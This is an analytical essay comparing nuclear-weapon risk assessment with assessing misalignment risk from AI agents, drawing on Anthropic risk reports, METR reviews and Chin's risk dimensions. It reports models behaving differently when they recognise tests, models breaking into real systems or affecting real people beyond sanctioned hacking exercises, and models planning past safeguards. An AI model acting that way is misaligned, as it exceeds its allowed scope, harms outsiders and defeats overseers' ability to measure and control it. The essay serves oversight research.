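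AI companies' safety frameworks first focused on misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic's safety policy had so far taken effect mainly to address "high-stakes human misuse", though it also contained commitments about misaligned models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, describes one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also treats the two separately. But its test for misalignment is largely a test of whether a model is able to reason about its situation well enough, and stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Developers can measure what a model is able to do more easily than what it is inclined to do, so a rule about misalignment can become a rule about capability.

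### Agency as two entries in seven

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each of six risks along seven dimensions to avoid a simple division between misuse and misalignment. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction | Sudden loss of control | War caused by an AI race |
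|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintended harm | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something harmful or failing at something useful | Competent | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people or AI cause it | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single | Single | Variable |
| Linearity | A simple chain of events or feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
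| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders | Internalised | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effect | First | First | Second |

The first two risks differ only in intent and entity, so moving the agency from a person to a machine changes two of the seven entries. In Chin's account, an AI that takes over need not intend the catastrophe, but it must be competent enough to make and carry out plans that lead to one.

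Each entry calls for different safeguards. A company can check its customers to guard against deliberate misuse. To guard against harm that the AI itself causes, it can build AI without goals or make agents' activities easier to see. Listing the risks separately is a sensible way to find gaps in a company's precautions.

None of Chin's seven dimensions records whether a hazard responds to defences. Chin classes sudden loss of control as a linear risk and suggests traditional risk management techniques for linear risks. A system that plans its way past one safeguard after another may well follow a simple chain of events, but giving each safeguard a fixed probability of failure would mislead an assessor in that case. An eighth dimension for adaptation would fix this. Some of the existing entries are also debatable. For example, Chin classes the harm from a biological weapon as internalised,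 although a pandemic would kill people who had nothing to do with the AI or the attacker. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that the scheme assigns no probabilities.

METR used a simpler scheme in a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity. Means are roughly capabilities, motives are propensities, and opportunity depends on the safeguards.

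### Anthropic's report and METR's reply

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues, including Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic judged the risk for its later Mythos Preview model to be very low but higher than for previous models. By August 2026 it was calling the risk low. Like the State Department in 1951, readers of these phrases can't be sure what odds the writers had in mind.

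Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers its models as of 15 July and considers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The February 2026 *Risk Report* called the first of these "sabotage". The new name, "misalignment in high-stakes settings", no longer implies that the model intends harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi criticises the company for not making cyberattacks a core threat.

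The case about misalignment rests on several claims, each of which would limit the danger if another failed:

- The models probably can't do much in secret.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that would affect the models' behaviour in general, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little harm.
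- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of these.

The first claim is about capability, the next three are mostly about propensity, and the last is about safeguards. Someone assessing a warhead would not need the middle three.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how it trained these particular models, and tests of how they behave. It rates what each line shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". This is legitimate if the four lines are reasonably independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model is badly misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned.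 Four independent lines reduce the probability to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same fact, they count as one line and reduce it only to just under 8%.

If the models recognise tests, the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from current ones could be wrong for the same reason, since both generations might have looked safer than they were. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count as independent.

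Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explained METR's October verdict, a best guess that limited capabilities were keeping the risk low. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

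The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and checked its argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR (2026) had earlier reached a similar split verdict when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report didn't support its conclusion, and would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

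It matters which part of an assessment makes the total risk small. In this invented example, two AI models have the same chance of causing a disaster this year.

| | Chance that it would try | Chance that it would succeed | Total | Total if success becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Better hacking skills could make model A a hundred times more dangerous but model B only twice as dangerous. By METR's reasoning, Anthropic's models are closer to A. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, that length would have grown by about 85% between 15 July, the date Anthropic's report covered, and 20 October, when METR published its review.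 It would grow tenfold in a year, so the EU code's annual review seems too infrequent, although the code also calls for lighter checks in between.

Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into being better at defeating safeguards, and the safeguards may improve too. Still, METR was already less comfortable about a related risk in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

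### When a system can recognise a test

If an engineer tests 3,000 switches from a warhead's safety system and none fails, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The result applies to other switches of the same design in similar conditions, because a switch works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

A clean record of 3,000 trials with an AI agent supports the same statement only about situations that the agent can't tell apart from the trials. Imagine a model that misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate will be

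0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

In real use, where it seldom suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10%. If the next version has the same two rates but recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate will drop to about 1.2%. The developer might then report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although customers would notice no improvement.

In one real case of this kind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos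 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either cause would lower the rate of misbehaviour, so the rate alone can't show which is responsible.

A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them online. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would attack a real company. Tests like these could overstate the danger in ordinary use, so an assessor can't correct for the effect of this belief simply by adding a safety margin to every result.

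Machines without agency can also be built to detect tests. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI would be to study agents doing real work, which helps as long as the agents don't know when they are being checked. But while the cars' emissions could be measured after the harm had begun, assessors need to know how a model would behave in a catastrophe before one happens.

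METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the evidence that it was aligned. Cotra (2026), who works on such investigations at METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saying there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies' safety claims, and wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions.

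### A stored warhead and an AI agent

The comparison with nuclear weapons is easiest to judge by asking the same four questions about both hazards. Before that, each hazard needs a clear boundary. Here, one hazard is a single warhead at a storage site, together with its guards and maintenance crew. The other is a single AI agent that works for a company and has access to its network, together with the staff who supervise it. The assessment period for both is one year.

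| Question | Hazard | Evidence available | Main unknown | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Warhead | Design drawings and reports of past accidents | Combinations of faults that nobody has thought of | An accident or inspection that reveals a new fault |
| | AI agent | Transcripts of tests and incidents | Harmful routes that the agent could find and the assessor hasn't | A new tool, password or connection |
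| How likely is it? | Warhead | Tests of components, and decades without an accidental nuclear explosion | Shared faults, and the reliability of the guards | Moving the warhead, or a change of staff |
| | AI agent | Rates of misbehaviour in tests, and monitoring records | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests | A new version, new instructions, or a safeguard it learns about |
| How bad would it be? | Warhead | Its yield and the population nearby | How governments would react | Storing it farther from a city |
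| | AI agent | The systems it can reach, and the damage from past incidents | Whether it could gain more access than it was given | Fewer permissions, or a more capable model |
| Over what time? | Warhead | Its age and maintenance schedule | When a political crisis might put it on alert | A crisis, or a treaty |
| | AI agent | The measured pace of AI progress | How soon the model will outgrow its safeguards | The company's next upgrade |

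Assessors have much more raw evidence about AI agents than about warheads in fires. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. However, an earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four, and a Claude model used to look for misconduct by other Claude models could share their faults.

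The two likelihoods are also uncertain for different reasons. With 9 bad runs out of 43, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35% from sampling error alone, if the runs were independent. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how the model would behave in an office. AISI gave it a hacking task and turned off its usual cyber safeguards, whereas an agent that handles invoices has a different task and keeps its safeguards on. For the warhead, engineers understand the conditions fairly well, but the chance of an extremely rare event is hard to estimate.

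The agent is not necessarily the greater risk. If the warhead has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in a year and would kill 200,000 people, the expected loss is 0.2 deaths a year. An agent that could kill 1,000 people would need a one-in-5,000 chance of doing so in a year to match that. The evidence in the table doesn't show whether a particular agent's chance is above or below one in 5,000, though it is presumably far below for an agent that can reach only the invoices.

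Some of the best safeguards for nuclear weapons and AI agents are similar. Taking away an agent's network access is like keeping a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives, as early American crews did. Both safeguards leave the system less ready for use, since the bomb has to be assembled first and the company bought the agent to use the network, so the always-never dilemma applies to both. But an assessor who restores the agent's network access after six months should not reuse the old risk estimate, because the company may have upgraded the model in the meantime.

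### Launching a missile and releasing a model

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting American AI policy. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Others have looked to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for controlling AI. Gibbons thinks the government instead needs to create time to deal with the threats.

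Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many people dislike leaving either decision to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

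But the two decisions lead to harm in different ways. A president who orders a launch chooses the target, and the missiles can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. A company that releases a model chooses no victims, and in Gibbons's account the harm comes later, when other people use the model for attacks, fraud or false information. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, after which anyone can use and improve a dangerous capability. This objection is about access, as Bostrom's easy nukes were, and it would hold even if no AI system ever chose its own actions.

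Agency adds a further problem because a model can act before anyone releases it. A warhead stays in storage if the president gives no order, but a company that has not released a model may still have many copies of it writing code and running experiments on its own network. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use, and METR's pilot study concentrated on agents used inside AI companies for the same reason. Requiring a second person to approve each release would not control these copies, so someone would also have to approve what they can access inside the company.
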